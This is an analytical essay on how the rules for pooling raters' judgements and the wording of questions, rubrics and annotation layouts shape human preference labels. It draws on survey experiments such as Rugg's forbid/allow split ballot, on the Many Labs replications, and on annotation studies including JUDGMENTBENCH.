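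Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, argue that a group's result should not depend on which of several equivalent framings it uses. For example, a form could ask for a yes or no on each of the four possible combinations of accuracy and safety, instead of asking about the two separately. With the same three raters, three combinations get one vote each, so the majority rejects all four. Cariani and colleagues find reasonable rules that avoid this dependence, but these have drawbacks such as failing to treat everyone alike. They propose letting the collective judgement be incomplete, which means an organisation that followed them would sometimes have to report that its panel had no verdict.

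### When scores can be added

The conflict disappears if raters give numerical scores, the overall score is a weighted sum and everyone uses the same weights. Let s_ic be rater i's score on criterion c, and w_c the weight of that criterion. With n raters,

mean of totals = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_c w_c s_ic = Σ_c w_c × [(1/n) Σ_i s_ic] = total of means

Averaging each criterion across raters before adding the criteria together gives the same result as adding each rater's scores first, because only the order of addition changes. If three raters score an answer on two equally weighted criteria and give it 5 and 1, 1 and 5, and 1 and 1, their totals are 6, 6 and 2, which average about 4.67. Each criterion averages about 2.33, and these averages also add up to about 4.67.

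Medians do not have this property. In the same example, the median total is 6, but the median on each criterion is 1, so the criterion medians sum to 2.

Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that no rule for combining numerical judgements on linked variables, such as two scores and their sum, can meet six conditions together. The rule must accept any consistent judgements, return consistent results, treat people alike, be neutral between any two sets of judgements that divide the group, pool each variable separately, and leave the result unchanged if one more person comes to agree with it. Averaging additive scores meets the first five conditions but fails the last. If half the raters say 10 and half say 20, the mean is 15, but it rises when a rater moves from 10 to 15. Because every score affects the mean, a rater who finds it too low can also raise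 it by exaggerating.

Three common features of rubrics break the additive result.

A vote records which response a rater scored higher, but not by how much. Suppose rater 1 prefers A by one point on both accuracy and safety. Rater 2 prefers A by one point on accuracy and B by two on safety, and rater 3 prefers B by two on accuracy and A by one on safety. With equal weights, A wins the vote on each criterion by two to one but loses the overall vote by two to one. The average margins are consistent, at zero on each criterion and zero overall. The additive result therefore doesn't apply to pairwise preference labels, even when every rater adds up scores in the same way.

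With a veto, the total is not always the sum of the criteria, so the mean of the raters' totals can differ from the total calculated from their mean scores. Suppose the total is accuracy plus safety, but zero if safety is below 2. One rater gives 5 for accuracy and 5 for safety, for a total of 10, and another gives 5 and 1, for a total of 0. Their mean total is 5, but their mean scores are 5 and 3, which give a total of 8. Multiplying criteria can also create a difference. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The average estimates of the first two multiply to €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion.

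Weights that differ between raters add a further term for each criterion, equal to the covariance between raters' weights and their scores:

mean of totals = Σ_c [(mean weight on c) × (mean score on c) + covariance of weight and score on c]

If one rater cares only about accuracy and gives an answer 8 for accuracy and 4 for safety, while another cares only about safety and gives the reverse scores, each rater's weighted total is 8. If the weights and scores are averaged across raters first, each criterion has a weight of one-half and a score of 6, so the total is only 6. The gap disappears if raters' weights are unrelated to their scores, but raters may well give higher scores on the criteria they care about.

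### Pooling the criteria or the verdicts

The argument for pooling by criterion is strongest when the criteria are matters of fact and the organisation has already decided how to combine them. Suppose A is more accurate and at least as safe, and each rater has a 65% chance of being right about each criterion, independently. Only about 42% of raters will then get both right and say that A wins. By the jury theorem, the majority of a large panel will almost certainly be right about each criterion but wrong on the overall question. Pooling by criterion also gives the organisation reasons for its verdict.

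But voting on each criterion separately can lead the organisation to announce a result that most raters reject, or even all of them, as with the forum post. It also gives whoever writes the list of criteria influence over the outcome. And small panels can do better with the overall question, because a rater who wrongly passes A on one criterion will often still reject it on the other. If A in fact fails both criteria, three raters of the same accuracy correctly reject it about 96% of the time when they vote on the overall question and about 92% of the time when they vote on the criteria.

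Pooling verdicts makes more sense when an organisation wants to know which answer people prefer. It lets raters weigh the criteria as they see fit and count merits that the rubric's author left out. But raters can form a majority for incompatible reasons. Raters 2 and 3 agree that A loses but disagree about accuracy and safety, so a developer who wants to improve A can't tell from their verdicts what to change.

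Asking people which pooling procedure they prefer may not settle which one to use. Bonnefon (2010) ran two experiments in which each participant saw the judgements to be pooled in both positive and negative terms. Changing the framing could reverse which procedure participants preferred, and so produced large swings in the collective judgement they endorsed.

### Overall and itemised judgements in practice

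Real raters may also change their answers when a rubric splits an overall question into parts. If each rater's overall verdict matches what their own answers on the criteria imply, any conflict between the pooled verdict and the pooled criteria is the discursive dilemma. Otherwise, some raters are either judging differently when the question is split or combining the criteria by a rule other than the rubric's.

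In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise preferences among 51 practising lawyers. They took 30 tasks from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey and had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, write answers that were meant to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, such as depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer of each grade against an expert-written rubric or compared the three answers in pairs. Lawyers alternated methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

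| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher grade | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation between pooled and intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where pooling put excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The discursive dilemma cannot account for the gap of 12.7 percentage points in the first row, because those figures describe verdicts before pooling and the dilemma does not change any rater's verdict. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since Yang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points. Pooling then widened the gap because it amplified the votes' modest lean towards the better grade but could not correct an order built into the rubric. The additive result holds within the rubric method because each total was a sum of points on a scale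 common to all lawyers.

One reason for the difference is that the rubrics' individual criteria seldom separated answers of different grades. On positive criteria, such answers received the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons. The rubrics were still relevant to the six qualities. The researchers checked 84 items in five rubrics, and 67 of them concerned those qualities, mostly completeness.

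Length is another factor. The higher-grade answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced the lower-grade answer with one longer than the excellent answer. The share preferring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one, it accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference above chance. Yang and colleagues caution that longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis, and that regenerating an answer may change more than its length. Either way, the lawyers' comparisons reflected something that the rubric points mostly did not measure, so what they judged had changed.

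*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence. The researchers gave edited rubrics only to language models, so their results on added examples and context show how closely a model's scores match existing human labels, not how people respond to new wording. They also compared human overall scores with human scores on separate criteria, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of items in the same order and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Tau was 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681 for three sets of school essays, and between 0.53 and 0.55 for language models' responses to instructions.

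Some of the disagreement on essays must arise because different people gave the overall and itemised scores, and because one of the itemised rubrics included spelling and similar conventions, which the overall raters were told to ignore. The pooling rule also matters, because Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one. A rater who thinks excellent ideas outweigh a clumsy style can rank two essays that this rule leaves unranked, and so appear to disagree with their own scores.

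The data on instructions offer a cleaner comparison, because the same three experts judged the same responses both on a scale from 1 to 5 and with a yes or no for each part of the instruction. Huynh and colleagues ranked the itemised judgements by the proportion of yes answers, which gives every part equal weight. If an expert cares more about one part than another, their overall scores would depart from that ranking without being inconsistent. The correlation that Huynh and colleagues report combines these differences in weighting with careless answers, real changes of mind and any effect of the order of pooling. Someone could separate these by comparing each expert's overall scores with their own itemised answers before pooling either.

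## Survey experiments on reworded questions

Survey researchers have studied rewording since at least 1941, mostly with a design called the split ballot. They write two versions of a question, give each respondent one at random and compare the answers. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* lists simple ways to split a sample, such as a coin toss, the last digit of a phone number or a computer program. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in everything else that could affect their answers, including their opinions, education and patience, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two percentages is at most about 3 points, so chance will almost never produce a gap of 10.

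As in the opening medical query, nobody answers both versions, so researchers cannot tell who would have changed their answers, or how many people would have. In the best-known example, Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. As Frankovic reports, 75% would not allow such speeches but only 54% would forbid them. At least 21 people in every 100 would therefore have answered the two questions inconsistently, but the true number could be as high as 71:

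| How a person would answer the two questions | Fewest inconsistent people | Most inconsistent people |
|---|---|---|
| Would not allow the speeches and would forbid them | 54 | 29 |
| Would not allow them but would not forbid them either | 21 | 46 |
| Would allow them but would also forbid them | 0 | 25 |
| Would allow them and would not forbid them | 25 | 0 |

In both columns, 75 people would not allow the speeches and 54 would forbid them, so both fit Rugg's results. The right-hand column seems absurd, because a quarter of the population would both allow and forbid the same speeches, but we need a theory of how people answer questions to rule it out.

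### Forbidding and not allowing

Rugg's percentages differ between sources. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives 62% and 46%. The two pairs of figures are consistent if the higher pair leaves out people with no opinion, who would have made up about 17% of one group and 15% of the other.

*Is "Popular Rule" Possible?* (Frankovic and Bartels, 2003) describes several later experiments. Some come from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey in the United States. Others come from Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, holds data from over 200 experiments in 34 surveys.

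| Survey | Subject | Would not allow | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugg, 1941 | Speeches against democracy | 75% | 54% |
| Schuman and Presser, three experiments in the mid-1970s | Speech by a communist | 44–48% | About half as many |
| General Social Survey, 1989 | Marriages between black and white people | 32% | 19% |
| General Social Survey, 1989 | Speech by a communist | 35% | 34% |

None of these rewordings changes which side has the majority. Most of Rugg's respondents with an opinion opposed the speeches under both wordings, and in every other row opponents are a minority under both wordings. Rugg's rewording would have affected an organisation that needed a two-thirds majority to act, since opposition passes that mark under one question and falls well short under the other.

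Changing the noun had a larger effect. According to Bartels, 20–25% of respondents to the General Social Surveys of 1984 to 1986 said that the country spent too little on "welfare", but 63–65% said so about "assistance to the poor". He regards the two as names for the same set of programmes. If they are equivalent, the rewording turned a minority into a majority, though a respondent could reasonably take the longer phrase to cover more than welfare payments.

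Such gaps are unusual. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, calls double-digit differences the exception and reports no effect in her own experiments with different versions of politicians' names. Even the contrast between "forbid" and "allow" gives inconsistent results. Bregje Holleman's meta-analysis of all such experiments since 1940, *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, found that people are generally more likely to answer "no" to "forbid" than "yes" to "allow", and that the effect is large on average but varies enormously. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, conclude from the same meta-analysis that some new experiments should be expected to find the opposite. An organisation therefore cannot correct its own results by subtracting the average effect reported in the literature.

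### Two large replications

Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment in 36 samples, 25 of them American, as part of the Many Labs project. They also repeated Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 "Asian disease" experiment, which compares describing outcomes as lives saved with describing them as lives lost. They report effects as Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

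| | Forbid or allow | Lives saved or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6,292 | 6,271 |
| d in the original study | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| d in the replication (99% confidence interval) | 1.96 (1.88 to 2.04) | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) |
| Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction | 97% | 86% |
| Share of the variation between samples not due to chance | 76% | About 0% |

It is hard to accept Klein and colleagues' conclusion that the original study underestimated the effect of "forbid" and "allow". A d of 1.96 between two groups of equal size means their percentages differ by at least 66 points, three times the gap in Rugg's survey.

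The likely explanation is the scoring. Suppose 85% of people favour free speech and the wording affects no one. Then 85% say yes to "allow" and 15% say yes to "forbid", and an analyst who compares these figures without reversing one of the questions gets a d of 1.96. The value of 0.65 for Rugg's study also suggests this explanation, because his 75% and 54% give a d of about 0.62 if the analyst compares the rates of yes answers, but about 0.45 if the analyst reverses one question. If the replication was scored by comparing yes answers, its huge effect mostly reflects support for free speech, and the variation between samples may only show that this support differs from place to place.

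The result for lives saved and lost doesn't have this problem, because the options are the same under both descriptions. The effect was about half as large as in the original. If the two programmes are about equally popular overall, a d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with about 49 for the original. That is still enough to flip a majority, for instance from 64% in favour of the safe programme to 36%.

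The size of this effect hardly varied between samples, whether participants were in a laboratory or online, in the United States or elsewhere. But all of them read the same problem. In their commentary on the project, *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer urge researchers to include several versions of the content so that they can generalise beyond one of them. In the error model for labels, the 6,271 participants precisely estimated the effect of one rewording on one item, but adding participants could not show how much the effect varies between items.

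### Agreeing with a statement or choosing a side

Some people tend to say yes whatever the question, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. The psychologist Douglas Jackson gave people both a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes and a version with every statement reversed. Many people who agreed with the first also agreed with the second.

We can check for acquiescence in a split ballot by adding the percentages of people who say yes to two opposite questions. If everyone answers consistently, the total is 100. Acquiescence pushes it above 100. In Rugg's experiment, 25% said yes to "allow" and 54% said yes to "forbid", a total of 79. People said no more often than they would have if they had answered consistently, so acquiescence can't explain the result and may have made the gap smaller.

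Other pairs of statements do show acquiescence. Kamoen and colleagues describe a 1967 study by O'Neill in which people were more likely to agree that advertising leads to better products than to disagree that it leads to poorer ones. In a 1974 study by Falthzik and Jolson, seven of twelve statements produced the same pattern when the researchers inserted "not".

Evidence is mixed for the expectation that a forced choice between two sides removes the advantage of the side that the question mentions. In a 1982 review of the older experiments, Molenaar concluded that people choose an option more often when a yes-or-no question mentions it alone than when they also see an alternative. Schuman and Presser found that adding "or oppose" to a question that already implied the possibility of opposing made little or no difference. The two conclusions may be compatible, because a respondent asked "Do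 you favour this law?" hardly needs reminding that one can oppose it, while someone who reads a one-sided claim about advertising may not think of the opposite claim.

Kamoen and colleagues provide the evidence closest to preference labels, because their respondents judged texts. In twelve split-ballot experiments, Dutch readers read and rated a text, such as a magazine for members of an epilepsy charity or a leaflet on organ donation. One group rated their agreement with positive statements such as "The text is personal", another rated their agreement with negative statements such as "The text is impersonal", and a third placed the text on a scale from "impersonal" to "personal". The experiments used the same thirteen pairs of words but differed in their texts, readers and rating scales.

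Across the twelve experiments, texts scored better on the negative statement than on the positive one in five of the thirteen pairs. Readers were more likely to disagree that a text was impersonal than to agree that it was personal. Ratings on the two-sided scale matched those for the positive statements. If acquiescence were the main influence, texts would have scored best on the positive statements, worst on the negative ones and in between on the two-sided scale.

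For "personal" and "impersonal", the average difference was 0.59 points on a scale of about seven points. A difference of that size could easily mislead a company that compared its texts' average ratings with a fixed pass mark. The effect varied widely between experiments, and Kamoen and colleagues found no consistent effect for eight pairs, including "clear" and "unclear". They found a consistent effect for "simple" and "complicated" but not for "easy" and "difficult". A team that rewords a rubric can therefore learn little about the likely effect from an experiment on a near-synonym.

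### From question to answer

A change of wording can affect any of the four steps of answering: comprehension, retrieval, judgement and mapping the judgement to an option. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may differ at the first step, because people take them to refer to different things. The options can also change how people understand a question. In a 1985 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and others, which Klein and colleagues also repeated, people reported how much television they watched. For some, the options ranged from half an hour a day or less to more than two and a half hours. For others, they ranged from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. Fewer people in the first group reported watching for more than two and a half hours. The researchers attributed this to people inferring from the options what is normal. The replication found almost the same effect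 as the original, with a d of 0.49 compared with 0.50.

In a 1950 experiment, 36% of Americans said the country should let in communist newspaper reporters. According to Bartels, that figure rose to 73% among people who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into communist countries. Everyone got the same target question, but the earlier question made people think about treating both sides equally, so the effect seems to have worked through retrieval.

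The leading explanation for "forbid" and "allow" concerns the last step. It holds that a person's opinion stays the same, but that saying yes to "forbid" takes stronger opposition than saying no to "allow". Suppose opposition to the speeches follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold for not allowing them is then −0.67, based on Rugg's 75%, and the threshold for forbidding them is −0.10, based on his 54%. Everyone who would answer the two questions inconsistently is between these thresholds, and all of them switch in the same direction, as in the left-hand column of the first table.

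Suppose raters of forum posts shift their thresholds by the same 0.57 standard deviations when the question changes from "Should the forum allow this post?" to "Should the forum forbid this post?". If 95% would not allow a post, 86% would forbid it, and the majority stays the same. If 60% would not allow it, only 37% would forbid it. The majority label changes for any post that between 50% and 72% of raters would not allow. But the order of posts from most to least opposed does not change, as long as the threshold moves equally for all of them.

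Several studies support this account. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) examined whether "forbid" and "allow" lead people to consult different attitudes or to express the same attitude through different answers. She used correlations, which suit this question because a change of threshold alters how many people say yes but need not alter how their answers relate to their other views. Her later paper, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes from experiments that people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but express them differently, and that the two questions are equally valid.

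Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, fitted a mathematical model to people's answers and reaction times for "allow" questions on medical and ethical issues, then tested which versions of the model could predict the data for "forbid" questions. The successful version had a higher threshold for "forbid". This is stronger evidence than a good fit to both sets of data, because the researchers had not used the "forbid" answers to estimate the model.

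Attitudes may still move if people receive new information while considering the question. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments with 655 participants, who read arguments for and against euthanasia, genetically modified organisms or barbecues in public places. Participants' attitudes moved further from their initial views when the issue was whether to forbid something than when it was whether to allow it. In one experiment, participants also judged the arguments on each side more evenly when the issue was whether to forbid. A change of threshold alone would not have these effects. Raters are more like these participants than like Rugg's respondents, because raters also read new material with the question already in mind.

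The fourth explanation, satisficing, is that people save effort by giving the first answer that seems good enough. As evidence, Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which respondents did not read every option in a list, and findings that people take more shortcuts as a survey gets longer. Satisficing can explain why the order of options matters, but it does not fit the results for "forbid" well. Chessa and Holleman suggest that people look for extra arguments before they agree to a ban, which takes more effort.

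### Weak and strong opinions

Many survey researchers have assumed that wording mostly affects people who don't care much about the issue. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions to indifferent people, who support neither forbidding nor allowing something and so answer "no" to both. They report supporting data from four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Holleman's meta-analysis also suggests that attitude strength matters, because the size of the effect depended partly on the issue's complexity.

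Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested the assumption that people with weaker attitudes are more affected by how a question is asked. They used 27 split-ballot experiments in national telephone surveys of Americans. Some changed the wording of a question, and others changed its form, its place in the survey or the order of its options. Respondents then said how strongly they felt about the issue, how important it was to them or how certain they were. None of these measures reliably separated people who were affected from people who weren't.

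One of their experiments shows how much the scale matters. Interviewers asked whether oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25, and varied which possibility they mentioned first.

| | Said "used up" when it came first | Said "used up" when it came second | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain (477 people) | 7.8% | 16.7% | 8.9 points | 2.4 |
| Not very certain (254 people) | 28.7% | 47.0% | 18.3 points | 2.2 |

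In percentage points, the effect was twice as large among uncertain people as among certain ones. Krosnick and Schuman compared odds instead, because percentages have less room to shift in a nearly unanimous group, and by that measure the two groups responded about equally. Odds are the right comparison for studying the psychology of answering, but an organisation that counts votes has more reason to care about percentage points. Uncertain people moved further on that scale because their opinions were more evenly split.

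The experiment could also have missed a real difference. With these sample sizes, the change in log-odds among uncertain people could have been from almost nothing to nearly twice the change among certain people, so the case against the assumption depends on the whole series of experiments. In a 1979 experiment on abortion, asking a different abortion question first shifted the responses of uncertain people by 28 points and those of certain people by 10, a statistically significant difference. Three repetitions found no significant difference between the groups, and in one of them the certain people shifted slightly more. A similar experiment on trade with Japan also found no significant difference.

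Hippler and Schwarz could still be right about "forbid" and "allow", since indifferent people aren't necessarily unsure. Someone may have thought hard about an activity and firmly concluded that the government should neither ban nor endorse it. That person would report a certain and perhaps important opinion, but would answer "no" to both the "forbid" and the "allow" question. On the threshold account, the effect of wording depends on how close someone's opinion is to the thresholds. Well-informed people can also respond to wording. Bartels describes a study in which Americans rated "pro-life people" more warmly than "opponents of abortion", and "pro-choice people" more warmly than "supporters of abortion". The pattern held among more and less informed respondents, and on both sides of the issue.

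Hiring confident or knowledgeable raters therefore does not guarantee protection against wording effects. It may reduce majority flips by making the votes less evenly split, but only if those raters also agree with each other.

### From survey questions to preference labels

Survey respondents are often asked about abstract policies they have rarely thought about, while raters have the texts in front of them. If wording affects answers by changing what people remember, it should matter less to raters, who can reread the material. But if wording moves the threshold for giving an answer, rereading does not reduce its effect. The results of Kamoen and colleagues fit the threshold explanation for some words, since their readers had just read the text. They do not show whether wording would have had a larger effect on questions about an abstract topic, because none of the twelve experiments compared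 such questions with questions about a text.

Most survey questions ask for a judgement of one thing, but many preference labels compare two. If a new wording makes raters more severe towards both by the same amount, the effect cancels out. The same kind of cancellation occurs in survey trends. The General Social Survey asked two questions in more than one form in both 1974 and 1982. The form affected the answers in both years, but the measured change in opinion between those years was about the same with each form.

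Pairwise comparisons can still invite acquiescence if they are worded as "Is A better than B?", which favours A, rather than "Which is better, A or B?" The wording can also change which features raters attend to. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reviews studies in which some people decided which of several options to choose and others decided which to reject. Negative features had more influence on the people who were rejecting. This amounts to reweighting the criteria, which can flip the labels on pairs that force a trade-off. For organisations that collect pairwise labels, these studies are more relevant than the larger literature on "forbid" and "allow".

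Survey respondents move from one topic to another, but a rater may apply the same rubric hundreds of times. With practice, the rater could settle on one reading of "helpful", which would reduce noise but carry the same wording effect into every label. Tired raters might instead stop thinking about the question and rely on whatever the wording suggests. Earlier items may also influence later ones, as the question about American reporters did. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with a split ballot that asks each person one question. They would need to randomly assign wordings to raters who label many items, then compare the size of the effect early and late in the session.

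Raters also differ from survey respondents in their training and in what they are paid to do. Detailed guidelines should reduce wording effects that come from misunderstanding, but raters who skip the guidelines will still rely on the wording of the question. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues suspected that survey researchers' advice to use plain, unambiguous terms would also improve labels, but they knew of no research that had tested it on labelling instructions.

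## Experiments that give annotators different instructions

Several research teams have tested labelling instructions by giving different versions to different annotators who judge the same items. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tried some of the smallest changes. Annotators in one task rated how offensive a social media comment is, using five labels from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and those in the other named the emotion in a text, using 13 labels such as "joy", "guilt" and "no-emotion".

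For each task, the researchers wrote a basic instruction and altered it in nine ways. Ten people labelled each text under each of the ten versions. Each person saw only one version for a task and labelled 20 texts with it, so the design is a split ballot repeated over many items. The researchers chose six of the nine alterations by how much they had changed the answers of language models, mixing large, medium and small effects. We therefore can't infer the effect of a typical rewording from the results.

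To compare an altered version with the basic one, Li and colleagues counted how often raters gave each label to each text under each version. They then calculated a chi-square statistic, which is larger when the two sets of counts differ more, and pooled it over all the texts.

| Change to the basic instruction | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| "or" before the last label becomes "and" | 562.9 | 425.4 |
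| Labels in capitals | 529.4 | 404.8 |
| Labels in a different order | 607.2 (p < 0.05) | 360.8 |
| Misspelt labels | 511.3 | 469.9 (p < 0.01) |
| Request to be careful | 530.9 | 465.2 (p < 0.05) |
| Request for a confidence score | 612.2 (p < 0.05) | 390.4 |
| Request for a justification | – | 427.2 |
| Added definitions | 631.8 (p < 0.01) | 372.9 |
| Synonyms for the labels | – | 766.7 (p < 0.001) |
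| Labels of different strength | 621.4 (p < 0.01) | – |
| Scale from 1 to 7 instead of five labels | 704.2 (p < 0.001) | – |

Values without a p-value were not significant. The two columns cannot be compared because the tasks had different texts and different numbers of labels.

Changing "or" to "and" had no significant effect in either task, and neither did capital letters. Changing the answer options had the largest effects, but those changes are also the hardest to defend as equivalent. The emotion synonyms replaced "sadness" with "grief", "boredom" with "monotony" and "guilt" with "regret". A rater who reads about a cancelled picnic might accept "sadness" but not "grief". In the offensiveness task, the top label changed from "very offensive" to "extreme", so a consistent rater could reasonably use it less often. Comparing a scale from 1 to 7 with five labels also requires deciding which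 points match which labels.

Reordering or misspelling the labels does not change their meaning, so a significant result from either is better evidence of a wording effect. But each of these changes was significant in only one task. The researchers also reordered the labels differently in each task, reversing the five offensiveness labels and shuffling the 13 emotions. They gave offensiveness raters a definition of the concept and of all five labels, while emotion raters got one sentence telling them to pick the main emotion the writer was expressing.

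Answer options may matter most because raters can't avoid them. Li and colleagues suspect that some people stopped reading the instruction once they knew the task, but everyone still had to pick a label for every text. Asking for a justification increased the time people took from 7 or 8 minutes to about 16, without significantly changing their labels. But in *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) found that people who had first discussed their own experience with a chatbot rated ambiguous posts as more harmful than other annotators did, and agreed with each other less, even though both groups used the same rating scale.

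The p-values in the table call for some caution. Li and colleagues ran 18 tests and do not mention correcting for the number. If no change had any effect, we would expect about one result below 0.05 by chance, and they found eight. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003. The results for the synonyms and the seven-point scale are certainly below that, but the others may not be. The tests also treat the texts as independent, although each person labelled 20 of them and a severe rater would affect all 20.

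However, this kind of test can easily miss a small shift. The offensiveness sample was about a tenth of the dataset, or roughly 150 comments. If a new wording moved 5% of raters from one common label to another on every comment, it would typically add fewer than 20 points to the statistic, but a statistic of this size varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 33. The results for "and" therefore make a large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one that would matter to an organisation with many close votes.

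### How far apart two groups would be under the same wording

Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the labels that each text received under two versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Here p and q are the shares of raters who chose a given label under each version, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all the labels. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when the two groups have no label in common.

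The average distance between people's labels under the basic instruction and under an altered one was 0.32. Without a baseline, that number means little, because two groups of ten people would also differ if they read exactly the same words. We can estimate by how much. When the shares are close together, the divergence is approximately

JSD ≈ (1/8) Σ (p − q)² / m

Suppose two groups of n raters answer under the same wording, and a share s of the population would choose a given label. Sampling error gives (p − q)² an average value of 2s(1 − s)/n. Dividing by s and adding up over k labels gives 2(k − 1)/n, because the shares sum to one. An eighth of this is

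average JSD under the same wording ≈ (k − 1) / (4n)

With five labels and ten raters in each group, the result is 0.1 nats. Its square root is 0.32, the same as the average Li and colleagues report.

This comparison assumes that their figures are square roots, although they refer only to "Jensen–Shannon divergence". Their results suggest that the assumption is right. Some of the distances for language models are as high as 0.79, which is impossible for a divergence in nats but possible for its square root. A divergence in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, could also be that high, but then chance would produce a distance of only about 0.14, and changing "or" to "and" would have doubled it. The square root is the likelier explanation because some standard software returns it under a very similar name.

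The formula is less accurate for the emotion task. With 13 labels it gives 0.3 nats, whose square root is 0.55, but the average distance was about 0.33. Ten people use only a few of the 13 labels for any one text, and the approximation is poor for labels that hardly anyone chooses.

Changing "or" to "and" should make no difference, so the distances it produced, 0.31 for offensiveness and 0.32 for emotion, can serve as a rough baseline. The other eight changes to the offensiveness instruction produced distances between 0.29 and 0.35, so none was far above the baseline, including those with significant chi-square results. In the emotion task, all the distances were between 0.29 and 0.34 except for the synonyms, which reached 0.44.

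Divergences roughly add up, so we can square the synonym distance and the baseline distance, then subtract the baseline. That leaves about 0.09 nats, the divergence between a vote of 71 to 29 and a vote of 29 to 71. Replacing the labels with synonyms clearly changed the results. For most of the other alterations, the distances look like what ten raters would produce even if the wording stayed the same.

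Li and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten raters may have inflated the human distances. The language models' average was lower, at 0.22, but they had 100 answers per version. With that many answers and five labels, chance would produce a distance of only about 0.1. People's higher average therefore does not show that they are more sensitive to wording. The researchers could have measured the human baseline directly by giving the basic instruction to a second group of ten.

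### The same questions in five layouts

Labels can also change when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to one of five layouts of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All annotators first read the same definitions and examples. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and three annotators labelled each of the 3,000 tweets under each layout.

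| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators applied both labels least often when the two were on one screen, whereas a consistent chooser would give the same labels under all five layouts. The gap of 7.4 points between the highest and lowest shares of offensive language is too large to be due to chance. Even if annotators' individual rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, which would be a lot, the standard error of the difference between two groups of about 185 people would be only about 2 points.

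The evidence that the order of the two screens matters is weaker. Annotators found hate speech in 29.6% of tweets when the question about it came first and in 28.2% when it came second. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for this difference, which would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But treating all 18,000 or so labels as independent gives a t of only about 2.1, and accounting for the dozens of labels each annotator supplied should normally reduce it further.

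Kern and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, in which the order of the screens mattered more. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when they judged it first and 39.3% when they judged it second. They labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both labels were on one screen and about 34–35% when the labels were on separate screens, whereas in the 2023 experiment the single screen produced the lowest share.

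As with "forbid" and "allow", published effects are a poor basis for corrections. An organisation that used the 2022 results to adjust labels from a single screen would have lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive, but according to the 2023 results it should have raised it. Details other than layout may explain the reversal.

Kern and colleagues offer two explanations for the low rates on a single screen. Annotators may have ticked one label and moved on without considering the other, as survey respondents often do when asked to select all that apply. Or seeing the labels together may have led them to think about the difference between hate speech and offensive language and treat the two as alternatives. The button for hate speech always came first, and the researchers say they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

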